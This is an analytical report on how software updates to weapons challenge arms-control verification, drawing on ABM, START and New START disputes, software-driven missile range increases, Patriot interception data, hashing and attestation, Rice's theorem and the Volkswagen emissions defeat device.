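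The speed and range limits on targets describe roughly the same missile. In a simple model without air resistance, a missile whose engine cuts off at 5 kilometres per second can fly about 3,200 kilometres, and one whose engine cuts off at 7 kilometres per second can fly almost 9,000. The speed limit still matters for a target on a very steep path, which can come down fast even though it lands nearby.

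These limits would have covered any new software that a state tested against a fast target, but not software it tested only against slow ones. For example, a program might let an interceptor use tracking data from a distant radar or satellite, giving it more time to reach a fast warhead. Engineers could test most of that program against a permitted target and check the rest in simulation. Russia objected to the American proposal for this reason, and the objection applies to software more than to anything else.

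The limit on interceptor speed had a similar weakness. An American fact sheet, *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997), defines the slower systems by their "maximum demonstrated velocities". Like the INF Treaty's range rule for ballistic missiles, this definition relied on what the owner had shown. Software controls a missile's path, and a winding path wastes energy, so an owner could demonstrate a lower speed than the missile was able to reach.

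The 1997 agreements never took effect, so nobody ever had to judge a real software upgrade against their limits. Russia ratified them in May 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, but the Clinton administration never sent them to the Senate. The United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

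### The satellite shot of February 2008

Six years after the withdrawal, the US Navy gave a missile defence system a new role within weeks. An American spy satellite had failed soon after its launch in December 2006 and was about to fall to Earth with roughly 450 kilograms of toxic fuel on board. On 20 February 2008, the cruiser USS Lake Erie, northwest of Hawaii, destroyed the satellite at an altitude of about 247 kilometres with an SM-3, the interceptor that Aegis Ashore later used on land.

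The Navy mainly changed software, in the ship's Aegis combat system and in the missile. A satellite moves at almost 8 kilometres per second, much faster than the missiles the SM-3 was designed to stop, and it looks different to the interceptor's sensor. The Navy modified three missiles but needed only one. Pentagon officials described the modifications as temporary and one-time, and the Navy said it would reverse them on the two unfired missiles.

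There is no good reason to doubt that the change was reversed, but reversing a software change means less than reversing a physical one. The Navy could restore the old program and still keep a copy of the new one, along with everything its engineers had learned from a successful shot. Other governments had only the American statement to rely on. Russia and China suspected that the danger from the fuel was a pretext for testing an anti-satellite weapon. China had destroyed one of its own satellites a year earlier.

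Hardware still limited how high the interceptor could reach. An interceptor that leaves the atmosphere at 3 kilometres per second can coast up about 500 kilometres at most, and many military satellites orbit higher than that. Software could not raise that limit, but from then on an adversary could reasonably assume that an update would let every Aegis ship with SM-3s threaten satellites in the lowest orbits.

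The shot also shows how narrow the 1997 wording was, because it limited the speed of a "ballistic target-missile" and a satellite is not a missile. If the statements had been in force, the Navy could have argued that it could practise against an object faster than any strategic warhead. The vaguer American reading of 1972 would have given Russia a stronger objection, because an interception at 247 kilometres is plainly "inconsistent" with shooting down aircraft. But Russia could have made the same objection to the SM-3's ordinary tests, which also took place above the atmosphere.

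### Observable differences on bombers

The ABM Treaty's drafters looked for a test that would reveal a weapon's new role, while the SALT II negotiators tried to make a bomber's role visible on the aircraft itself. One way they did this was through functionally related observable differences, described earlier for Soviet tankers. Bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles were another problem, because they counted toward a separate limit. The agreed statements on Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* page list "heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles" with ranges over 600 kilometres among the categories whose numbers the two sides had to keep up to date.

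A B-52 equipped to carry cruise missiles looks much like one that isn't, especially when no missiles are on its wings. The US Air Force therefore gave the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles a curved fairing where the front of each wing joins the fuselage, so that the Soviet Union could count them by satellite. The fairing did almost nothing for the missiles.

Neither kind of difference would register a change made only in software. If the Air Force had loaded a cruise missile program into a B-52G without the fairing, the satellite pictures would have stayed the same. But a difference that is really functional can make the software harmless, because a tanker with no bomb bay or weapon mountings cannot drop bombs. The fairing offered no such protection because it was only a label, and the Soviet Union had to rely on the Air Force to attach it to the right aircraft. (Cruise missiles also needed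 pylons and wiring, which took longer to fit than a program.)

### Telemetry

During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, a stream of measurements such as acceleration, fuel use and the timing of each stage. Its engineers need the data to find faults, but a foreign listening station can use it to estimate how heavy a payload the missile carries and how many warheads it can release. The missile's owner can encrypt the signal to keep foreign stations from reading it.

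SALT II allowed encryption except where it would impede verification of the treaty, which left each side to decide which measurements the other needed. By 1984 the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. START, signed in 1991, was much stricter. With a few exceptions, it required each side to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test of a long-range ballistic missile without encryption, and then hand over recordings with the information needed to interpret them. New START relaxed this rule. The parties exchanged data on an equal number of launches, at most five a year for each side, and the side that conducted the launches chose which launches to share data from.

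Of the three tools, only telemetry could reveal a change made purely in software. If a new program made a missile release five warheads instead of three, the data would show the manoeuvres. They would also show a change in how the missile steered or shut down its engines. START's rule was strong for detecting such changes because it covered every test.

A change in accuracy would be harder to detect, because the listener does not know exactly where the missile was aimed and the navigation errors that matter may be tiny. American intelligence had misjudged Soviet accuracy despite years of studying the tests. Telemetry also provides no information about software that has never flown. The owner could test a missile with one version and load another afterwards, though few commanders would want to rely on software that had never guided a real missile. START's rule covered only long-range ballistic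 missiles, so an upgrade like PAC-1 would have produced no data to exchange.

### Bombers and submarine tubes converted under New START

The nuclear treaties also let a state remove a weapon from the count by converting it for another purpose, much as the CFE Treaty did with disarmed trainers. Under New START, the United States removed nuclear equipment from 41 B-52H bombers, including the switch the crew used to enable nuclear weapons, and kept the aircraft for conventional bombing. It also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, by removing the gas generators that push the missiles out.

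On 5 February 2018, the deadline for both sides to meet the treaty's limits, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that these bombers and tubes were unable to perform their old role. Moscow argued that the United States could convert them back. It later said the United States was over the limit by 101 launchers and bombers, including four silos that the United States had reclassified as training silos. Washington replied that its procedures met the treaty's requirements, which did not include making conversions irreversible.

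Russia had a point about the tubes. A Trident II can carry eight warheads, so 56 restored tubes could hold 448, more than a quarter of the treaty's limit of 1,550. But to restore them, the Navy would have needed spare missiles and new gas generators, and each submarine would have had to come into port. That would probably have taken months, and some of the work would have been visible. The B-52Hs were harder to judge because the parts that separated a nuclear bomber from a conventional one were small, and the Air Force kept dozens of nuclear B-52Hs that looked almost identical from outside.

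The B-1B bomber had caused less difficulty because the Air Force converted the whole fleet to a non-nuclear role. It removed cable connectors and welded metal sleeves into the points where cruise missile pylons would attach. After that, even one B-1B with nuclear equipment would have been suspicious, just as a single banned missile would have been under the INF Treaty.

As with the trainers, inspectors verifying a conversion would not detect a change made only in software, because they check only for missing parts. Software alone still cannot make a converted submarine tube eject a Trident. But on an aircraft whose computers send every command over shared cables, engineers might write a program that bypasses a missing switch, and inspectors would still find the switch missing.

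The two governments never settled the dispute. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, its Foreign Ministry was still complaining about the converted bombers and tubes.

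## How weapons receive software updates today

Inspectors who look for missing parts cannot detect a software update, and armed forces now want many more updates. *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), an Atlantic Council report, urges the Pentagon to deliver new software continuously to both old and new weapons. It puts upgrades to existing weapons first, and a treaty would already have counted those weapons.

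### From written code to a loaded weapon

An update begins with a problem, such as a fault or an unfamiliar enemy radar. Programmers change the code and turn it into a file that the weapon's computer can run. Testers try the file in a simulator, often with the real computer connected to simulated sensors, and then on a test range. They also repeat old tests, because fixing one part of the software can break another.

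Once the results are good enough, an approving office signs the file. The office's computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The weapon's computer holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If someone alters the file on the way to the weapon, the signature no longer matches and the weapon's computer should reject the file.

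The file then travels over a military network or on a storage device that a technician plugs into the weapon. An over-the-air update reaches a weapon in the field through a communications link. The US Navy updated its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, according to Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. After loading the update, the weapon's computer typically runs a self-test and reports which version it holds.

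Procedures vary, and some older weapons may not check signatures at all, but no stage of an update requires changing the weapon's shape. A satellite might photograph a test, and a listening station might pick up encrypted traffic, but neither would show what the new code does. The signature wouldn't help a foreign government much either, because it proves only who approved the file.

### Four layers of software

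Firmware is software that is stored in a device, such as a radar transmitter or a fuze, and directly controls its hardware. Engineers tend to change it rarely because a bad version can stop the device from working. An outsider might notice new radar firmware if it changed the radar's signal, but would see no sign of new fuze firmware until the warhead exploded.

The main operating program navigates, steers and controls the weapon. Changing it can give the weapon a new role, as the first Patriot upgrade did. Engineers usually want to test such a change in flight, so outsiders are more likely to notice a change to this layer of software than to any other.

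Threat and mission data include maps, target coordinates and descriptions of enemy radar signals. The F-35, an American stealth fighter, carries files of these data for the region where it will fly. If a file is outdated, the aircraft may misidentify a radar even if its software works well. These data change often, usually need less testing than new software, and can normally be updated without any change that an observer could see.

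AI models for recognition or navigation are the newest layer. A recognition model is a file of learned numbers that a computer uses to sort images, for example into tanks and lorries. Engineers can retrain it on new images and replace the file without rewriting the program around it. An outsider would have to watch many attacks to see that the new model was better, because the old one also got some targets right.

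The software layer that an update changes matters for a treaty like the CFE, which required states to report new versions of their tanks and aircraft. A government would struggle to deny that a new operating program with its own name and flight tests creates a new version, but few would think to report an updated map.

### Changing programs in flight

In October 2020 the US Air Force updated software on a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane from the 1950s, while it was flying. The aircraft carried Kubernetes, a program that manages other programs in separate packages called containers. On a flight on 22 September, Kubernetes had pooled the power of four onboard computers to run machine learning programs.

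The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Performs First Ever Code Change On A Flying U-2* (2020) describes two updates. The first was a small program that wrote text and the time to a log file, and the second installed improved algorithms for automatic target recognition. The Aviationist dates the flight to 16 October, but a correction in C4ISRNET's *The Air Force updated the software on one of its oldest aircraft* (2020) gives 18 October.

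The update was probably more modest than the publicity suggested. The Aviationist could not establish how extensive it was or which sensor it affected, and thought that adding a container was closer to changing the configuration than changing the code. Still, the Air Force had changed what an aircraft could recognise while it was in flight, and the change would not have been visible from the outside.

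The Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft, meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, depend on a similar separation. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and safe, while mission autonomy software decides how to carry out a task. A government standard defines the connection between the two, so that any company's mission software can run on any of the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, this allows frequent updates without risking basic airworthiness.

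Two uncrewed aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* reported that outside suppliers were putting the open-architecture standard into both. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that the YFQ-42A flew a semi-autonomous mission with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program in February 2026.

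Later that month, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched between Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice during a single flight, and completed combat-like test tasks with each. According to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026), news of the test came within two days of a YFQ-44A flying with an air-to-air missile. Both programs were probably on board before take-off, so the test shows how easily an operator can switch programs, but not how quickly anyone can write or approve a new one.

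Switching programs would not matter under a treaty that counts aircraft, because an armed YFQ-44A would fit the CFE definition of a combat aircraft with either one. But a treaty that limited only aircraft with a particular kind of autonomy would be hard to enforce, since the owner could change an aircraft's status during a flight.

### More range from the same missile

The AIM-120 AMRAAM is the standard American air-to-air missile. In the autumn of 2024 an F-22 fighter fired the D model in long-range tests over Florida. The manufacturer, Raytheon, announced the results in September 2025 and said it had extended the missile's range significantly, mostly through software (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Raytheon Boosts AMRAAM’s Range ‘Significantly,’ Mostly with Software Changes*, 2025).

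The missile's rocket motor burns briefly, and then the missile coasts. Air is thinner higher up, so a missile on a higher path loses less speed to drag. The new software makes better use of the height and speed at which modern fighters release the missile. Jon Norman, a Raytheon vice president, said that the missile "always had the capability to go further" but that the company had not been able to use it.

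The D model also has a slightly larger motor, made possible by smaller electronics, and a more efficient battery. Raytheon would not say how much farther the missile now flies, and the Air Force did not comment before the article appeared. The claim that software accounts for most of the added range therefore comes only from the manufacturer, though it is plausible because drag affects range so much. Raytheon says that missiles now in production already have the extra range and that pilots need no new training.

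A guided rocket shows the same effect on a smaller scale. BAE Systems makes APKWS, one of the laser-guidance kits that could let a helicopter outside the CFE limits hit tanks. Janes' *BAE Systems enhances APKWS II range* reports that a software upgrade extends the rocket's range by 30 per cent by improving its flight path.

Software can extend a missile's range only so far, because the fuel contains a fixed amount of energy. Once the missile flies close to the best possible path, better software can add little. A rule that defines a missile's range by the best path its hardware allows would already include these gains.

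### Range limits that owners later lifted

Fully documented cases of an owner deleting a range limit from a missile's code are hard to find. The closest is that of BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together.

BrahMos originally had a stated range of 290 kilometres. Russia belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. India joined in 2016 and tested BrahMos at a longer range on 11 March 2017. BrahMos Aerospace's *BRAHMOS Extended Range (ER) missile successfully test-fired* (2017) said that membership had "removed caps on range".

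The BrahMos missile flew 450 kilometres, 55 per cent farther than before, according to Livefist's *‘True’ BrahMos Unleashed Today, Next 900-km Weapon*. Engineers had changed the software in the fire control system and the missile's mission computer, and had made some propulsion parts smaller. The work took less than a year, and the company planned to convert missiles already in service.

An Indian defence official told India Today that the changes "were always doable but we held ourselves back" because India was outside the regime. (A copy of the article survives in *BrahMos Cruise Missile*, a thread on an Indian defence forum.) The official's statement is good evidence that politics rather than engineering had set the 290-kilometre figure. It doesn't show that deleting a line of code would have been enough, because the propulsion system changed too. The missile's range under the INF rule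 for cruise missiles may well have been more than 290 kilometres already in 2016.

An Indian source said the navy could extend the range of its BrahMos missiles from 450 to 800 kilometres with "tweaks" to the software and fire control systems, according to The Week's *Deadlier 800-km range variant of BrahMos missile to be inducted* (2025). But the same source mentioned modifications to the new version's ramjet engine, so it is unclear whether an old missile could reach the full range without changes to its engine.

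Before a naval test of the BrahMos missile on 24 January, India closed an area of airspace about 900 kilometres long. Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km* described this as a strong sign that the missile could now fly that far. Governments have to warn pilots and ships about a long test, so a new range is difficult to demonstrate in secret. But a government could exaggerate a missile's range by closing more airspace than the test needs.

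The American Precision Strike Missile is a weaker case. In July 2019, a month before the INF Treaty ended, Roque's *US Army ready to extend PrSM range, delays flight testing* reported that the competing manufacturers would probably change the missile's software to extend its range past 499 kilometres. Brigadier General John Rafferty, who ran the programme, thought the basic design could reach 550 kilometres, according to Defense News' *How far will the Army's Precision Strike Missile fly* (2019).

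When the army tried to fire the missile farther in October 2021, it lost telemetry at 499.2 kilometres, 800 metres short of the INF threshold (Breaking Defense, 2021). The general in charge was confident that the missile had gone farther. The United States first used the missile in combat in 2026, against Iran (Liang, 2026, *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran*). No public account establishes that software alone provided any extra range.

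Software can also restrict what a launcher can fire. In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had altered the HIMARS launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, ballistic missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. The United States wanted to prevent strikes on Russian territory. According to LB.ua (2022), American officials said the modifications involved both hardware and software. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* covered the same report.

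Ukraine received ATACMS the following autumn. The United States kept the transfer quiet to surprise Russia, and the first public sign of it was an attack on Russian-held airfields in October 2023. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2023) relays a Ukrainian claim that the attack damaged at least nine helicopters. The restriction on the HIMARS launchers is well reported, and it is a reasonable guess that somebody had removed it by then. The attack doesn't confirm this, because Ukraine also had a tracked launcher that could fire the missile.

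### Russian ballistic missiles and Patriot

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified two ballistic missiles, the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal. The missiles now dived steeply or manoeuvred just before impact, and this less predictable path made them harder for Ukraine's Patriot batteries to hit. A Western official told the newspaper that the first sign of the change was a fall in interception rates, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

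The published rates differ, partly because researchers count different missiles and cover different periods. The Financial Times figures came from Ukrainian Air Force data. *Iskander*, from the British defence institute RUSI, used a Ukrainian researcher's dataset. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026), part of a monthly series supported by Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, gives a figure for July 2026.

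| Period | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Count given by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, before summer | 20 of 128 (16%) | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 67 of 179 (37%) | RUSI |
| Summer 2025 | 40–50% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| August 2025 | 37% | The Moscow Times |
| September 2025 | 6% | The Moscow Times |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 (18%) | RUSI |
| October 2025 | about 15% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
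| July 2026 | 28% | Welsch |

The fall in the interception rate from 37 to 6 per cent is less dramatic than it looks. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's counts imply that Russia fired only about 32 ballistic missiles in September, so 6 per cent would be two interceptions. The summer rate was also unusually high, and the October rate was close to that of early 2025, before anyone reported a modification.

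In most attacks Ukraine shot down either nearly all the missiles or none, which an average interception rate also doesn't show. RUSI found that six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions between June and September, and that Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks. If each attack has a 72 per cent chance of meeting no interceptions, five in a row will do so by luck about 19 per cent of the time. Some of the attacks hit places that no Patriot battery was protecting.

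There is better evidence that the missiles changed how they flew. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report, quoted by The Moscow Times, said that Russian improvements let missiles change trajectory and manoeuvre in flight. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, told the Financial Times that manufacturers often use interception data to refine a missile, and that Russia seemed to be doing so. According to Firstpost, the analysts think Russia probably upgraded the software, adjusting the missiles' guidance instead of adding expensive new hardware.

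RUSI examined this explanation alongside several others without reaching a firm answer. Russia might be firing the missile on a higher, steeper path, which would make it come down faster. The aerodynamic force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed would quadruple the force. The steeper path shortens the missile's range, but Russia could accept that because many recent targets lay within 200 kilometres of territory it held. Such a change might need little or no new software, because operators can already program most missiles to fly several paths.

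One weakness of that explanation is that PAC-3, the more modern Patriot interceptor, has hit test targets that flew faster than any Iskander, though the older PAC-2 missiles that Ukraine also uses may cope less well. Another possible explanation is better decoys. The Iskander can release six, and new software might help them deceive the interceptor's radar. RUSI thought this explanation best fitted the talk of a software upgrade but found no concrete evidence for it.

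A single Patriot radar cannot see in every direction, and Ukraine's air force said in *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) that it needed several radars to cover a city. By July 2026 Ukraine was also short of interceptors. Welsch attributes part of that month's low interception rate to Russia making its missiles' final approach considerably steeper.

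So software is a plausible but unproven cause. Ukraine had to stop the missiles whatever the cause, but under a treaty the cause would matter a great deal. A government accusing Russia of a forbidden upgrade could have pointed to falling interception rates and some unusual flight paths, but it would not have had a copy of the code. Even that evidence was available only because Russia was using the missiles in combat. In peacetime, the government would have had to rely on test flights.

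### Drones and jamming

Jamming gives drone makers in Ukraine a constant reason to change their software. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. If the drone's radio can tune to other frequencies, an update can move it to one the enemy is not jamming. The enemy then widens the jamming until the radio has no clear frequency left. At that point the maker needs a different radio, or a fibre-optic cable that the drone unrolls behind it.

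Some drones can finish an attack without their operator. Russia's Geran-4, a jet-powered drone in series production since January 2026, can keep tracking a target after it loses contact with its operator, according to Welsch. This requires both recognition software and a suitable camera, so an older drone without such a camera could not gain the ability from a software update alone.

An enemy can sometimes recover the computer from a crashed drone and get a better look at it than any inspector would, though the maker may have replaced the code by the time engineers have studied it. AI guidance can also fail under jamming, and Schmidt and Guertin mention troops who discovered this too late.

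### How fast updates arrive

Supporters of software-defined warfare often contrast decades of development with updates that take days. Schmidt and Guertin write that weapons can now change in "hours, days, or weeks". The contrast is somewhat unfair, because it compares the time to develop a new weapon with the time to change an existing one.

The first Patriot upgrade is a better baseline. It took about four and a half years from contract to the last unit, including roughly 17 months for distribution. A network could now cut distribution to days, but the upgrade would still take about three years if programming and approval took as long as before.

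War can shorten approval, as it did for Patriot's later software during the Gulf crisis. More recently, BrahMos went from the start of work to a successful test in less than a year. Raytheon tested the longer-range AMRAAM in late 2024 and had it in production by September 2025.

Nobody seems to publish a reliable average for how often weapons receive software updates. McNamara and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon track how often each programme releases software and how long it takes to repair faults, using the same measures everywhere, which suggests that good figures do not yet exist. One precise figure in circulation comes from Replicator, an American programme to buy drones quickly, which awarded some contracts within 110 days instead of the usual 12 to 18 months. But that figure measures how quickly officials sign contracts for new drones, not how quickly weapons receive updates.

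### What an update cannot do

A missile's hardware limits its range. General Rafferty thought the Precision Strike Missile could reach 700 to 750 kilometres, but only with new propulsion, and it still had to fit in a launch pod that holds two missiles. According to Defense News, the army was unwilling to give up that requirement for more range. A larger missile would need a new pod and perhaps a new launcher, which satellites might see.

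An update may also need more computing capacity than a weapon has. The F-35's current round of upgrades needs a new processor, so older aircraft cannot use all the new functions until mechanics replace their hardware. An inspector who knew which processor an aircraft had could therefore rule out some capabilities without reading any code. In July 2023, the Pentagon stopped accepting F-35s with the new processor because the software for it was not ready. It started accepting them again a year later with an interim version suitable for training.

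Testing is the slowest part of updating a weapon's software and the easiest to cut. Schmidt and Guertin argue that the Pentagon can now field new software faster than it can test it, and they cite a Defense Science Board study that found the gap was widening. Each update may affect other systems that exchange data with the weapon. In Project Overmatch, a US Navy effort to connect its forces, over-the-air updates delivered a new capability quickly, but checking that it worked with everything else was slow and complicated. The Pentagon has meanwhile made deep cuts to its independent testing office.

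Testing updates in simulation could help, and would also hide the tests from satellites and listening stations. A government could in principle prepare an update for its whole force indoors and release it in a day. But simulators are hard to build well. The Pentagon abandoned its first design for the F-35's combat simulator and started again. By the time the second one was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 F-35s.

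## What inspectors can learn from software

An update leaves few traces on the outside of a weapon, so negotiators who want to limit software may have to let inspectors examine the software itself. Inspectors can fairly easily check whether a file is the one the owner declared. It is harder to establish whether the weapon is now running that file, and hardest to establish what the program can do, which is usually what worries the other side.

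### Is this the declared file?

Armies already use hashes when they sign updates, and inspectors could use them too. Suppose a treaty requires each side to declare the program in its tanks' fire control computers. The owner runs the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a hash of 64 characters, and gives the other side the hash but not the file. Two years later an inspector chooses a tank, the crew runs its copy of the program through the same function, and the inspector compares the result with the declared hash. If even one bit of the file has changed, the hashes will look completely different. As far as is publicly known, nobody can construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

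The inspector also has to trust the computer that calculates the hash. If the host supplies it, the host might have programmed it to display the expected characters. If the inspector brings it, the host will worry that it also copies the program. The two sides could build several identical devices together and let inspectors pick one to use and another to take home and examine.

A matching hash shows that the file has not changed, but inspectors who have seen only the hash still don't know what the file does. Correcting a spelling mistake on the gunner's display changes the hash as thoroughly as adding a new weapon mode, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters. An army that updated its software every month would have to declare a new hash each time, and the other side would learn only how often the software changed.

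The parties would also have to agree on which files to declare. If they left out the maps, target libraries and settings that a program reads, an owner could change what the weapon does without altering the declared file.

### Is it the file now running?

A crew could show inspectors the declared file on a disk while the tank runs a different one. Attestation, in which a chip provides signed evidence of the software a computer is running, is meant to prevent this. The chip holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. As the computer starts, it hashes each program before running it, and the chip keeps the hashes in a record that later programs can add to but not erase. The inspector then sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the record so that the computer cannot replay an old answer. If the signature is valid and the hashes match the declared ones,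 the inspector has good evidence of what the computer loaded when it started.

This can still go wrong. If the program has a flaw, someone may be able to alter it in memory after start-up without changing the record. The chip may also be genuine but attached to the wrong computer. For example, a spare computer behind a panel could run the declared program while another computer aims the gun. An expert might rule this out by tracing the cables, but the host would have to open up the tank.

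Choosing the chip is probably a bigger difficulty. Attestation works reasonably well for rented servers because the owner and the customer both trust the chip's manufacturer. A weapon's chip would probably come from the state under inspection or one of its allies, and the inspected state would have years to extract the key in well-equipped laboratories. Using a chip made by the other side would avoid that problem, but armies don't want a rival's chips in their weapons.

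Attestation also confirms only what is running at one moment. In the Aegis Ashore dispute, it could have confirmed which program the Romanian site was running on the day of a visit, but not which one the United States might load the next day. Looking for the missing fire control hardware would have shown more about how quickly the site could change roles. A weapon could instead attest every hour over a radio link, but the messages might reveal where it was and whether it was switched on. Data centres stay in one place, which is one reason proposals for monitoring them rely on attestation.

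### What can the program do?

Inspectors who had the complete code, and knew that the weapon was running it, would still have to work out what the code could do. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits how far they could automate this. He proved that when the answer to a yes-or-no question about what a program does varies from program to program, no general procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

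Suppose, for example, that someone had a perfect checker for the question "Will this program ever fire without a human command?" Take any program that contains no instruction to fire, and add one at the end. The new program will fire only if the old one reaches its end, so checking the new program would show whether the old one ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

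Strictly, the theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, although even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, too many to check in practice. More importantly, the theorem rules out only a method that works on every program, while inspectors need to understand just a few. Engineers can prove that a particular program will never do a certain thing, especially if its programmers wrote it to be easy to check. A practical checker could also return "unclear" when it can't decide, and a treaty could require the owner to simplify the program until the checker returns yes or no.

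Inspectors can also learn from testing a particular program, but tests are better at showing that it can do something than that it can't. If the program fires without a command in a single test, inspectors know that it can, but 1,000 tests in which it behaves well show only how it behaves under similar conditions.

AI models are harder to analyse than ordinary programs because they rely on learned numbers rather than readable instructions written by people. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that examining a model's files does not reveal whether the model would make a conflict worse. It contrasts this with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which used the same first stage.

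### Volkswagen's diesel software

A test of a program can mislead badly if the program can recognise the test. In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's engine software used signs like these to detect the test. The software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had this software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

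Neither hashes nor attestation would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the regulators were mistaken about what the program did. The cars on the road could run exactly the program that had passed the test, so the hashes would have matched, and a chip could have correctly confirmed that the program was running.

Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) reported that researchers at West Virginia University had found a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat behaving differently in normal driving than under test. The researchers measured exhaust emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test, so they did not need to see the code. By then Volkswagen had been selling such cars for about six years.

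In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later analysed the software that Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler had used to cheat emissions tests. They developed a way to search engine firmware automatically, without running it, and found a potential cheating device in more than 400 of some 900 firmware files spanning eight years, according to CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes*. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because they were looking for a known kind of trick in one family of engine controllers, all made by Bosch. But they had copies of the firmware and knew from the scandal what to look for, whereas an arms inspector would probably have neither advantage.

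According to a news release from UC San Diego, the car manufacturers enabled the code by entering specific parameters. So the same program could be harmless in one car and illegal in another, depending on its settings. If a treaty required states to declare programs but not settings, an owner could cheat by changing the settings.

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in the release that testing on rollers was "just not enough anymore". The equivalent of a road test for a weapon would be watching it in ordinary use. But a car produces exhaust on every trip, whereas a missile may show a forbidden ability only in a war. Researchers can also buy or rent a car without telling the manufacturer why, but no inspector can do that with a missile.

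### Tying a car's approval to its software

Carmakers now change cars after selling them, much as armies change weapons in service. UN Regulation No. 156 therefore ties a vehicle's approval to identified software. Under the original text from the UN (2021), a manufacturer can give an approved system, such as the brakes, a software identification number. The manufacturer must keep a register of all the software each number covers, before and after every update, with the version and a checksum or hash. An inspector can read the number or the software versions through the car's standard diagnostic port.

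Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the approval relied on. This includes checking whether the update will "add, alter or enable" functions that were absent or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle, and whether the old test results still apply. If a change to the software leads to a new or extended approval, the identification number must change.

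The CFE Treaty had no comparable test, because its main definitions did not settle how much a tank had to change before it became a new version. Under a rule modelled on the car regulation, the test would be whether an update changed anything that determined how the weapon counted. A program that let a support helicopter aim guided missiles would meet this test because it could make the helicopter an attack helicopter, but more accurate aiming for a tank's gun would not, since accuracy did not affect how the treaty counted tanks. The word "enable" would also cover removing a restriction on the range of a missile that could already fly farther.

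The weakness is that manufacturers assess their own updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as "audit based". Officials assess the manufacturer's management system and hold interviews, but do not analyse every new program. The manufacturer's certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it if the company breaks the rules. A company that wants to sell cars has to take that seriously. A treaty body has no such power over a government, which could refuse to cooperate.

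The regulation would not necessarily have stopped Volkswagen either. If the cheating software is in the car when the authority first approves it, the register will record its hash. The regulation is designed to control changes to a vehicle that someone has already tested properly. It has applied to new EU vehicle types since July 2024, and since July 2022 if the manufacturer sends out updates after registration that affect approved features. According to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), another set of amendments became binding on 4 June 2026.

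### Keeping sealed records of each attack

Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton, and Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no hidden autonomous mode. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they suggested checking afterwards what the weapon had done. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to limit military robots.

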